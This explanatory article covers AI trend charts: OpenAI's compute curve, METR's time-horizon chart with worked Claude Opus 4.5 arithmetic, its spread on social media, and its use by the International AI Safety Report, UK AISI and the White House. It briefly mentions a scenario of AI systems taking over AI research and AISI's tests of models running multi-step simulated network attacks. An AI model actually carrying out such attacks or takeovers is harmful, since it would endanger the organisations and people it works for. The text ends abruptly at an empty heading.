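# How trend charts of AI progress shape beliefs about AI timelines

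## How is a trend chart of AI progress made and read?

A trend chart of AI progress plots a measure of that progress against calendar time, usually with a trendline through the points. Some charts plot an input to AI, such as the computation used to train a model. Others plot an output, such as test scores. People use these charts when they argue about AI timelines, which are beliefs about when AI will reach a stated level of capability. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has many definitions but roughly means AI that can match skilled humans across most cognitive work.

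Much of the public argument about AI timelines relies on two charts. One, which OpenAI published in 2018, tracks training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The other tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. Both charts have a logarithmic vertical axis.

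### Log axes and doubling times

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal additions: going from 10 to 20 takes as much room as going from 20 to 30. On a log axis, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so going from 10 to 20 takes as much room as going from 20 to 40, or from 4,000 to 8,000. Now take a quantity that starts at $y_0$ and doubles every $D$ days. After $t$ days it has reached

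$$y = y_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}, \quad \text{so} \quad \log_2 y = \log_2 y_0 + \frac{t}{D}$$

The right-hand equation describes a straight line with slope $1/D$, so a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. Steady exponential growth looks straight on a log axis because height there is the logarithm of the quantity. The line bends upward when the growth rate rises and flattens when it falls, though even as it flattens, the quantity may still increase by more each year than it did the year before.

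To turn a doubling time into a factor per year, count how many doublings fit into a year:

$$\text{factor per year} = 2^{365/D}$$

A doubling time of 365 days means a quantity grows by a factor of 2 a year, and one of 207 days means a factor of about 3.4. Halving the doubling time $D$ squares the annual factor because $D$ is in the exponent, so a doubling time of 103.5 days means growth of about 11.5-fold a year. Some writers measure growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Fivefold growth is 0.7 OOMs.

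### The compute curve

The older chart comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Danny Hernandez. They found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold in all. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb about chip progress, would have given a factor of 7 with a doubling every two years. These figures hang together: 300,000 is about 18 doublings, and 18 doublings at 3.4 months each take a little over five years. That is roughly the gap between AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of late 2017. (The post at first had a 3.5-month doubling, and an 18-month one for Moore's law, which made the comparison figure 12 rather than 7. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves that wording.)

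OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the chart at the centre of the post, plots only well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. Where a paper described its network in detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. For the rest, it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, and assumed that the chips ran at about a third of that peak. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. A threefold error moves a point by about half a power of ten, which is small on a vertical axis that covers more than five powers of ten.

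In its post, OpenAI noted that cost would eventually limit the growth and that past trends cannot show how long a trend will last, but it also called it a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop soon. Two months later, in a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, Carey (2018) argued that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable.

The 3.4-month figure is out of date. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a running estimate in *Trends in AI*, which puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5x per year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is 4x to 6x per year, or a doubling every 6 to about 4.6 months. OpenAI's sample included image recognition and game playing as well as language, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing. Still, five years of doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by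 about 200,000, compared with about 3,000 for doubling every 5.2 months.

A log axis is hard to avoid over ranges like these. Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10^17 operations on OpenAI's count, and training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 on Epoch AI's estimate, roughly a billion times as many. On a linear chart one metre tall, with Grok 4 at the top, AlexNet would sit a nanometre above the bottom. A linear axis is enough for some other measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI finds that the frontier ECI score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes a straight line on a linear axis. Readers therefore need to check the axis before they can learn much from the shape of a line.

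### How METR builds the time-horizon chart

A model's capabilities are harder to put on one scale than the compute that goes into it, because an ordinary benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) covers a narrow band of difficulty, and models soon go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. In an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein explained that the team wanted a vertical axis that could be used for many years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses human working time as that axis. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. The hours indicate the difficulty of the task, not the time the AI spends on it. When the AI succeeds, it is typically several times faster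 than a human, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The chart starts with a suite of tasks, originally 170. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with lengths from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. The team wrote another 66 tasks of a few seconds each, because models from before 2023 fail at almost everything longer and could not otherwise have been placed on the chart. One of the short tasks, picking the shell script from four file names, takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and converting data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to write a much faster version of a tool that tests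 trading strategies.

Most tasks then need a measure of how long they take a person. METR collected more than 800 attempts, 2,529 hours in total, from professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. For each task, it took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is an average taken on a log scale. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, not two and a half. This stops one very slow person from dominating the result. For 21 tasks, Kwa and colleagues relied on researchers' estimates instead. The times are noisy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts 80% of individual human times within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of 4.

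Next, the models attempt the same tasks using a scaffold, which is a program that lets them run commands and see the results. In the original study, each model attempted each task about eight times. METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, it sets the pass mark at roughly human performance.

Every model now has a long record of passes and fails, with more fails among the longer tasks. To turn that record into one number, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

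$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success and $t$ is the time the task takes a human. METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each model, giving less weight to each task that has many near-duplicates. When $t$ equals $h$, $p$ is 50% for any value of $\beta$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how steeply $p$ falls as tasks get longer.

Each model then becomes one point, with its release date on the horizontal axis and $h$ on a logarithmic vertical axis. The trendline uses only models that were at the frontier when they came out, twelve of them in the 2025 paper. It is an ordinary least-squares line through the logarithms of their horizons. The horizons ran from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (2025), and the slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trust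 this slope more than any single point because all the models face the same tasks. If the one-hour tasks happen to be easy, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the whole line moves up with little change in its slope.

### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.5

In December 2025 METR published its first measurement of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The two figures differ because they are read from the same curve at different success rates. The curve has only two unknowns, so these two points are enough to determine all of it.

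Setting $p$ to 0.8 in the formula gives the relation between the two horizons, which METR writes as

$$h_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $h$ = 289 minutes and $h_{80}$ = 27 minutes, $\beta = \ln 4 / \ln(289/27) \approx 0.585$. Multiplying by $\ln 2$ gives the slope in log-odds per doubling of task length, about 0.405. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Because $e^{0.405}$ is almost exactly 1.5, the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.5 each time the task length doubles.

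The predicted odds of success are even for a 289-minute task, and each halving of the task's length multiplies them by 1.5. The odds are therefore 3 to 2, or 60%, at about 2 hours 25 minutes, and 9 to 4, or 69%, at 72 minutes. A one-hour task is about 2.27 halvings below 289 minutes, which gives odds of 2.5 to 1 and a predicted success rate of about 71.5%.

| Task length (human time) | Predicted success, Claude Opus 4.5 |
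|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71.5% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.5's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no length at which it suddenly becomes incapable, and it still fails a fair amount on tasks far shorter than its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out shortly before it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists a 50% horizon of 173 minutes for the OpenAI model under the original suite, and METR had put its 80% horizon at 32 minutes. The same arithmetic gives it a success rate of about 70% on one-hour tasks, nearly the same as Claude Opus 4.5's. Claude Opus 4.5 is well above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on a chart of 50% horizons but slightly below it on a chart of 80% horizons.

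How far should anyone trust the curve? The 95% confidence interval on the 50% figure ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's statement, as *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reproduces it on the forum LessWrong, attributed the high upper end to a shortage of long tasks and added that a true horizon above 20 hours would be a surprise. One commenter there noted that the model had passed about a quarter of the tasks of two to four hours and about half of those of four to sixteen. The smooth curve gives 53% to 63% for the shorter group, so it misses a dip in the record. (Mostly cybersecurity tasks fill that range, according to another comment, so the dip may be a matter of subject rather than length.)

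The fitted horizon can also move in ways that are not obvious from the raw results. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes although it passed almost 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours. It had failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the curve down. METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 after changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although the results were now strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The few failures on trivial tasks had made the original curve shallow, and a shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

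METR has since revised the Claude Opus 4.5 figure. Using the larger suite of January 2026, it measured 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. In March 2026 it removed a penalty term that had made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. I would not read much into any one of these changes, since the original interval was wide enough to contain them all, but they mean that "4 hours 49 minutes" is a first estimate of an uncertain quantity and is not precise to the minute.

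### From the points to a date

A reader who infers a year for AGI from the finished chart has gone through several stages, each supported by less evidence than the one before.

The points are measurements with the errors described above, and the highest ones, which readers look to for news, have the least data behind them. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and relies on estimates for the rest.

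The fitted line summarises the points, but it depends on the chosen shape and starting date (METR's doubling times range from 196 days down to 89 depending on where the fit begins). It also doesn't show why models improve, since the passage of time is not itself a cause. Rein told AXRP that he had been extremely sceptical of putting time on the horizontal axis because he expected progress to depend on haphazard decisions by individual companies. The regularity of the result changed his mind to some extent, and he now sees the trend as closer to an economic model in which competing firms keep putting in more money and compute.

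Extrapolation extends the line past the last point. Kwa and colleagues started from o1, a model with a horizon of 39 minutes, and calculated when a successor would reach one working month, or 167 hours. That is about 257 times longer, or eight doublings. At 218 days per doubling, slightly slower than their main estimate, this takes 4.8 years and leads to late 2029. Their fuller analysis had a central estimate of mid-2029. These dates assume that whatever produced the trend continues. Kwa and colleagues said their error bars left out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which together accounted for most of their uncertainty. Growth in training compute could also slow. Epoch AI attributes about a third of that growth since 2018 to longer training runs, which it expects to reach an economic limit of about nine months by around 2027. After that, compute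 growth could slow unless developers add chips faster.

Predicting a date for AGI from the chart requires deciding what time horizon counts as AGI, which the chart does not show. Kwa and colleagues state that their forecast concerns a one-month horizon on software tasks, "not 1-month AGI", by which they mean an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable humans who have a month for the work. They also point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, at the required success rate, would have an infinite time horizon, since no task would be too long for it. A straight line on this chart represents exponential growth, which eventually passes every finite horizon but never reaches an infinite one, so on that definition the trend would have to bend upward to reach AGI. Readers who want a date from the straight line have to pick a finite threshold. The line reaches a working year 3.6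 doublings after it reaches a working month, or about two years later at 207 days per doubling.

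## How did these charts spread through social media and the press?

Trend charts shaped expectations about technology long before METR published one. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), The Star's reprint of an April 2026 New York Times profile of METR, opens with two earlier examples. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue. (In 1975 he revised the rate to once every two years.) In the early 2000s the stock analyst Mary Meeker moved markets with slides on the growth of e-commerce, online advertising and mobile phones. Around the same time the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended Moore's curve back to the calculating machines of 1900 and forward to computers as powerful as a human brain.

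Kurzweil's curve and OpenAI's compute curve both plot computing power, which is an input to AI progress. Anyone who wants to use them to predict what machines will be able to do must first connect computing power to ability, as Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to do in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". METR's chart plots ability, or at least something that looks like it, so a reader can skip that step.

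### From blog post to slogan

METR published the time-horizon chart on 19 March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a blog post summarising the paper by Kwa and colleagues. The first paragraph contained the memorable claims that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, and that if this continued, agents would in under five years be doing much of the software work that takes people days or weeks. METR added that even if every measured horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival dates would move by only about two years, because a tenfold change is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months.

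The journal Nature covered the work the same day in *AI could soon tackle projects that take humans weeks* (Lovely, 2025), with the forecast in the headline and a note just below it that some researchers were wary of long-term predictions. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum later spoke to Megan Kinniment, one of the paper's authors, and called the exponential pace of improvement a shock.

The chart spread faster on social media, and with fewer caveats. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis write in their critique, *The latest AI scaling graph*, that METR's tweet "took off" and that the chart became very popular among AI forecasters, then reached the Financial Times. On 16 April OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. METR tested both, added them to the chart and found that progress was faster than the March trend, which gave people a reason to share the chart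 again. Marcus and Davis quote one post predicting that within twelve months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy cognitive tasks that take more than an hour.

Marcus and Davis blamed METR's blog and tweets for dropping the paper's careful qualifications. Their criticism of the blog post is only partly fair. In the post, METR described its robustness checks, warned of "substantial model error" and referred readers to the paper for the limitations. But it also wrote that "generalist autonomous agents" would be capable of a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend held for another two to four years. Someone who read only that sentence would not know that most of the test tasks involved software.

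Also in April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. It went viral in its own right. It came with a version of METR's chart that had a super-exponential curve, and METR's staff have said that many people first saw the chart this way. The scenario did not take its dates from the chart. Its authors have said that they had settled their timelines and finished most of the writing before METR published the chart.

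METR's staff also spread the news. The 80,000 Hours podcast interviewed Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, on 17 February 2025, a month before the paper came out, and later released the episode as *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*. The host, Rob Wiblin, said one hope of the show was to spread the information "so that people can flip out suitably". The episode also shows how figures can change in conversation. At one point Wiblin says models have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person an hour, but in his summary he says two hours, doubling every three to twelve months. Barnes agreed that this was very alarming, but said the scientist in her wanted to add caveats to the two-hour number.

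In July 2025, a METR chart took on a different meaning as it was shared on social media. METR had posted a thread estimating time horizons on nine other benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, computer use and self-driving. The median doubling time was about 4 months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months, and the horizons differed more than a hundredfold between benchmarks. METR called these estimates rougher than its own measurements because it had not run the tests itself and had to estimate how long the tasks take humans. An account called AISafetyMemes quoted the thread with the words "Incredible chart", said that progress was speeding up, and urged readers to show the chart to anyone whose AGI timelines made no sense.

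David Orban (2025), who had published a paper a few days earlier on what he calls "jolting" technologies, then quoted AISafetyMemes. He announced that METR's doubling time had dropped from seven months to four and that this confirmed his hypothesis. But the four-month figure was the median across the nine benchmarks, not an update to the seven-month figure, which METR had measured on its own set of mostly software tasks. METR did mention in the same thread that o3 and other recent models were above the old trend, which gave some support to Orban's claim of acceleration.

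The phrase "Moore's Law for AI agents", which AISafetyMemes put in quotation marks, was already becoming a slogan. *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, a popular explainer by AI Digest, converts the seven-month doubling trend into dates that readers can understand without mathematics, with agents doing tasks of one working day in 2027, a working week in 2028 and a working month in 2029. The page, last updated in March 2026, still gives these dates, but its opening lines describe agents that can do coding tasks of over fourteen hours, already longer than the working day projected for 2027. The two differ because recent models are well above the old trend line. AI Digest says the trend has sped up to a doubling every four months, which could bring month-long tasks in 2027, but warns that a line through so little data is less robust.

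### Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025

The result for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes, was the longest horizon METR had published. According to MIT Technology Review, a safety researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the model, tweeted that he would change the direction of his research because of the result. A colleague posted a joke about being scared and wanting their mother to pick them up.

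METR had published the wide error range along with the number. The upper end, over 20 hours, is about eleven times the lower, a gap of three and a half doublings, or two years of progress at METR's long-run rate. The lower end, 1 hour 49 minutes, is not far above the hour and a half that METR had reported for o3 in April. It would be unreasonable to conclude that Claude Opus 4.5 might be barely better than o3, because the models attempt the same tasks and comparisons between them are somewhat tighter than the separate ranges suggest. But the jump from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was far too uncertain to show that the pace of progress had changed. The Anthropic researcher may have had better reasons for his decision, since he could have been using the model for weeks.

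*How to game the METR plot* appeared the same day as the result. Its main complaint was that people in AI safety were making huge changes to their timelines and research priorities based on very little data. During 2025 the best models had moved through the range from one to four hours, where METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. In the discussion below the piece, one reader compared success rates at each task length and judged that Claude Opus 4.5 was a month or two ahead of schedule. The chart seemed to put it four and a half months ahead, and the reader thought that much of the difference came from the curve fitting. Another defended METR because the graph clearly showed the error bars, and blamed readers for reading too much into noise in the last data point.

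A co-author of the METR paper replied that he had been meaning to write about how people overrate and misinterpret the time horizon. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa set out the measure's limitations in a note for METR (2026). He wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. He also thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was just below the frontier or 20% above the previous best, a comparison that makes up much of the discussion of new models.

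### The chart in the general press, spring 2026

By the spring of 2026, the chart's fame had become a news story. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, wrote that readers might have seen it once, "or several thousand times". He proposed a variant of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. In his version, a measure that becomes a meme loses precision as it gains popularity. This is a columnist's aphorism, but the Orban episode fits it well. Two weeks later, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that "the most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon". The finance podcast Odd Lots hosted Joel Becker and Chris Painter of METR for an episode titled *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

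The New York Times profile, published the same month, said that researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers studied METR's chart "with Talmudic intensity". Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, told the paper that METR's time-horizon work had "escaped containment" in Silicon Valley's AI community and reached a wider public. Barnes said that METR hadn't expected such a clear trend or such a straight line.

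The profile also reported personal judgements from METR's staff that could not be read from the chart. The reporter asked METR's researchers how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, would begin that year. Their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%. Painter, METR's president, said it was the first year in which fully automating AI research within the year felt possible. These judgements come from people who know the data well, but readers of an article about the chart can easily mistake them for results.

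The reporter explained that the tasks cover only programming and AI research, that the chart doesn't measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover, and that MIT Technology Review had called it the most misunderstood graph in AI. But the reporter also wrote that the tasks agents could complete "reliably" were doubling in length, without mentioning that the chart uses a 50% success rate.

The profile also describes a randomised trial of AI coding tools that METR ran in 2025. Developers in the trial believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had become 19% slower. Sceptics cited the trial as proof that the coding revolution was mostly hype, much as optimists had cited the chart. METR released the chart and the trial within a few months of each other, so trust in METR can't by itself explain who shared which. In a follow-up in early 2026, METR estimated that the tools now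 probably gave a speedup of about 20%.

### Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026

In May 2026 METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours, the top of the range that METR's tasks can measure, and cautioned that measurements at that level are noisy. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please, described a "weekend brouhaha" on X and an enthusiastic poster who thought that AI was taking off. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* described the reaction over the same few days as panic. Each writer chose which posts to show, so we can't tell from either account whether delight or fear was more common.

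Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Marcus describes as usually sober, worried that the model had "broken" the graph, and the word stuck. According to Marcus, he meant that METR could no longer measure the limits of AI capabilities. Marcus called this a red herring because METR had run out of hard enough tasks only at the 50% success level. At 80% or 95%, the tasks still left plenty of room to measure improvement.

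Wildeford was right about the 50% horizon, because METR had too few long tasks to tell a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 40-hour horizon. Marcus was also right that the same tasks can still separate models at a stricter pass mark, but Kwa's January note shows that this helps only to a point. The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% one, so it is not a fully independent check. Measuring horizons at very high success rates also requires a far larger task suite, and Kwa estimated that 99% would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length.

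"Broken" can also suggest that AI progress has jumped ahead of its old trend. The result could not support that claim, because a lower bound at the limit of what a test can measure is compatible with both a jump and steady progress. Marcus pointed to a graph by the writer Ramez Naam that showed Mythos not far off trend on the ECI, a broader measure.

The overrun was predictable. When METR published a horizon of about an hour and a half for o3 in April 2025, one commenter calculated that doubling every three and a half months would bring models to 16 hours, where METR's tasks could no longer measure them, in another twelve months. Models reached that point in about thirteen months.

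Other posters extended the line much further. An X user called Lisan al-Ghaib joked that time horizons would reach 580 times the age of the universe. Getting there from 16 hours would take 52 doublings, or a little over 17 years at one doubling every four months. The joke relies on how easy it is to extend a straight line on a log axis. Marcus, however, reported that he kept seeing people seriously assume that the doubling would continue unimpeded.

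### Why the chart is easy to pass on

Commentators have offered several opinions about why the chart succeeded. Some are well informed, but none are based on counts of views or shares.

One explanation is that the vertical axis shows hours of human work, which mean something even to people who have never looked at a benchmark. Kwa counts this intuitive comparison with humans among the strengths of the time horizon. A reader of *How to game the METR plot* illustrated its effect by going back to the raw scores. On METR's original tasks, o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 scored 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%. Converted to time horizons, the same results make Claude Opus 4.5 look about twice as good as GPT-5 and three times as good as o3. The reader suggested that if METR had plotted the raw scores, sceptics would have shared the chart instead, as evidence that a year of enormous investment had raised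 scores by only ten percentage points.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a similar argument about a different figure from the same paper. Kwa and colleagues also plotted results for the messier half of their longer tasks, which are less tidy than test problems and so closer to real work. No model succeeded on more than 30% of them. Transformer argues that the project would not have had the same impact if METR had publicised that graph instead. This can't be tested, but a flat-looking chart that tops out at 30% seems unlikely to have been shared in the same way.

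The graph's design also helps it spread. The version that circulated in 2025 had familiar tasks marked along the vertical axis: answering a question at 15 seconds, counting the words in a passage at 2 minutes, and finding a fact on the web at 11 minutes. Marcus and Davis noticed that the technical paper contains neither this version of the graph nor any discussion of those tasks. They object that the labels are arbitrary, since the time it takes to count words depends on how many there are. This is a fair criticism of the labels as measurements, but they still make the graph easy to share. Viewers can recognise a task on the axis without knowing what a logistic fit is, and people can post the whole argument as one image, without the paper.

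METR's chart has stayed current because METR adds points as new models come out, and people can read each point as a sign of acceleration or slowdown. These updates seem to have helped keep the chart in circulation, since the points for o3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview each set off a new round of posts. METR warns that it may take some time to measure a model after release and that it skips some releases, so a gap on the chart may only reflect METR's workload.

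The New York Times reporter saw the chart as a Rorschach test, because techno-optimists cite it to claim that AGI is close, while people worried about AI safety cite it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. Marcus and Davis attributed its popularity to people repeating what they already want to believe. This is partly right, but it can't be the full explanation, because critics who don't share those beliefs also reproduce the chart to attack it, which helps it spread.

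Research on other charts gives some reason to expect this sort of split. In *Viral Visualizations* (2021), Crystal Lee and colleagues studied how coronavirus charts circulated in the United States, using quantitative analysis of Twitter and close observation of Facebook discussions. They found that people who distrusted the scientific establishment argued from data in much the same way as experts. Groups for and against masks drew very different conclusions from similar data. A clear, well-made chart may therefore not bring readers closer to agreement, even when they study it carefully. However, the study covered a public-health dispute and doesn't show which features of METR's chart made it spread so much further than other charts of AI progress.

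## How do governments, companies and investors use the charts?

Unlike most people who share METR's chart online, governments, AI companies and investors have decisions to make that could depend on it. Several of them have included trend charts, or doubling times from the charts, in documents about what they or others should do. To show that a chart affected a decision, we would need to identify the specific decision and have some reason to think that a slower trend would have led to a different one. Few of the documented uses come close to meeting that standard.

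### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest official use of the charts. Its section on what AI may be able to do by 2030 uses a chart of training compute from Epoch AI and a time-horizon chart from Kwa and colleagues. The report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to this second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel.

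Their time-horizon chart shows 80% horizons, which are about half an hour, rather than the better-known 50% horizons, which are about two and a half hours. The trend is the familiar doubling every seven months. If it continues, they expect AI systems to complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. These dates are consistent with the doubling time, since half an hour becomes an eight-hour day after four doublings, or 28 months, and a 40-hour week about 16 months after that.

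The main caveats come right after the projection. An 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions, and success falls as tasks get longer. The test tasks also lack features of real work such as limited resources, incomplete information and coordination between agents, so the results may overstate progress. The summaries nearer the front are worded less carefully. One describes agents as able to "reliably" complete some half-hour tasks, and another gives the 2030 projection without a success rate.

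Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. A summary puts growth in training compute by 2030 at 125-fold, while the main text, assuming fivefold growth a year, puts it at about 3,000-fold. The summary probably counts three years of growth and the main text five. A technical supplement says that models with a 50% success rate on tasks of two and a half hours fall below 25% on four-hour tasks. But the supplement also gives 80% success at 25 minutes, and a logistic curve through that point and the 50% point gives about 41% at four hours. Unless the 25% comes from raw scores, it makes success rates appear to fall much more sharply with task length than METR's method implies.

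Bengio and colleagues set out four scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, rather than treating the straight line as their forecast. They compare each scenario to an older technology. Stalled progress would resemble the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at 500 knots. Slowing progress would resemble antibiotic discovery after the 1960s. Continued progress would resemble Moore's law, and in that scenario the AI systems of 2030 can do many professional computer tasks that take a person a month. Accelerating progress would resemble DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020, and lead to AI that matches or surpasses humans at cognitive tasks. Only the Moore's law scenario amounts to extending the chart's line, along which task length grows from half an hour to a working month after 8.4 doublings, or just under five years.

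They consider all four scenarios plausible and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely. They recommend no specific policies but conclude that policymakers need contingency plans for more than one scenario. The chart is reasonable evidence for this modest conclusion because it shows that continued rapid progress can't be dismissed, but it doesn't help determine which scenario is most likely.

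The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* gave newspaper readers a shorter version. It repeated the 2027 and 2030 dates and added that this was the scenario in which AI becomes a real threat to jobs. It kept the statement that AI cannot yet reliably automate long or complex tasks, but left the 80% success rate out of its account of the projection. That omission matters to the claim about jobs, because failing one task in five would be a serious problem in many jobs.

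### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government tests advanced models through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which also measures trends of its own. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The UK government presented that report as putting "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of its thinking about AI. A much faster figure followed in May 2026, in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

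AISI's chart works like METR's, but its tasks involve finding and exploiting security weaknesses in computer systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and then two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored well above even that trend. For anyone planning two years ahead, the revision raises the projected increase in task length from 8-fold to about 34-fold.

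AISI's caveats are unusually thorough. It explains, for example, that in its setup it estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in its suite. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human completion times for them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the suite can't show how long tasks would have to be before the model started to fail. Leaving out any one model changes the pre-Mythos doubling time only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

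AISI also limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. The height of AISI's line therefore depends partly on the limit. The limit may also make the slope too shallow, because newer models gain more than older ones from having more tokens.

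To check its estimate of 4.7 months, AISI fitted a line to METR's 80% horizons for frontier models from o1-preview onward. This gave a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. (METR's fit from 2024, at the 50% success rate, had given 89 days.) The closeness of AISI's two estimates is some evidence that the trend isn't peculiar to one set of tasks. The evidence would be stronger if the two fits were independent, but they use the same success rate and start at about the same time.

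Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* soon attributed the 4.2-month doubling time to METR and described what was doubling as "AI software-engineering capability". But AISI had calculated the figure, and it referred to the length of tasks.

AISI uses the trend to support its advice that organisations invest in strong security now, though the advice would also be sensible if the doubling time were eight months. AISI also had more direct evidence from simulated attacks on small, undefended company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, in three of ten. AISI names one decision of its own, which is to build harder tests so that it can keep pace. But it would need harder tests once a model solved every long task, however slow the progress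 had been.

### The White House economists

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) discusses whether AI could pull some countries' economies ahead of the rest, as the Industrial Revolution did. According to AI News, its measures of progress include training compute, which has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every seven months for six years. The council says it focuses on what can be measured today because AI's future impact is uncertain. It also writes that the speed of change "cannot be overstated".

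The Council of Economic Advisers uses the figures to track progress and compare countries, not to predict a date for advanced AI. Its introduction credits the Trump administration with laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI through faster innovation, infrastructure and deregulation. That policy was already under way, so the figures illustrate the case for it and at most reinforced it.

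### Anthropic

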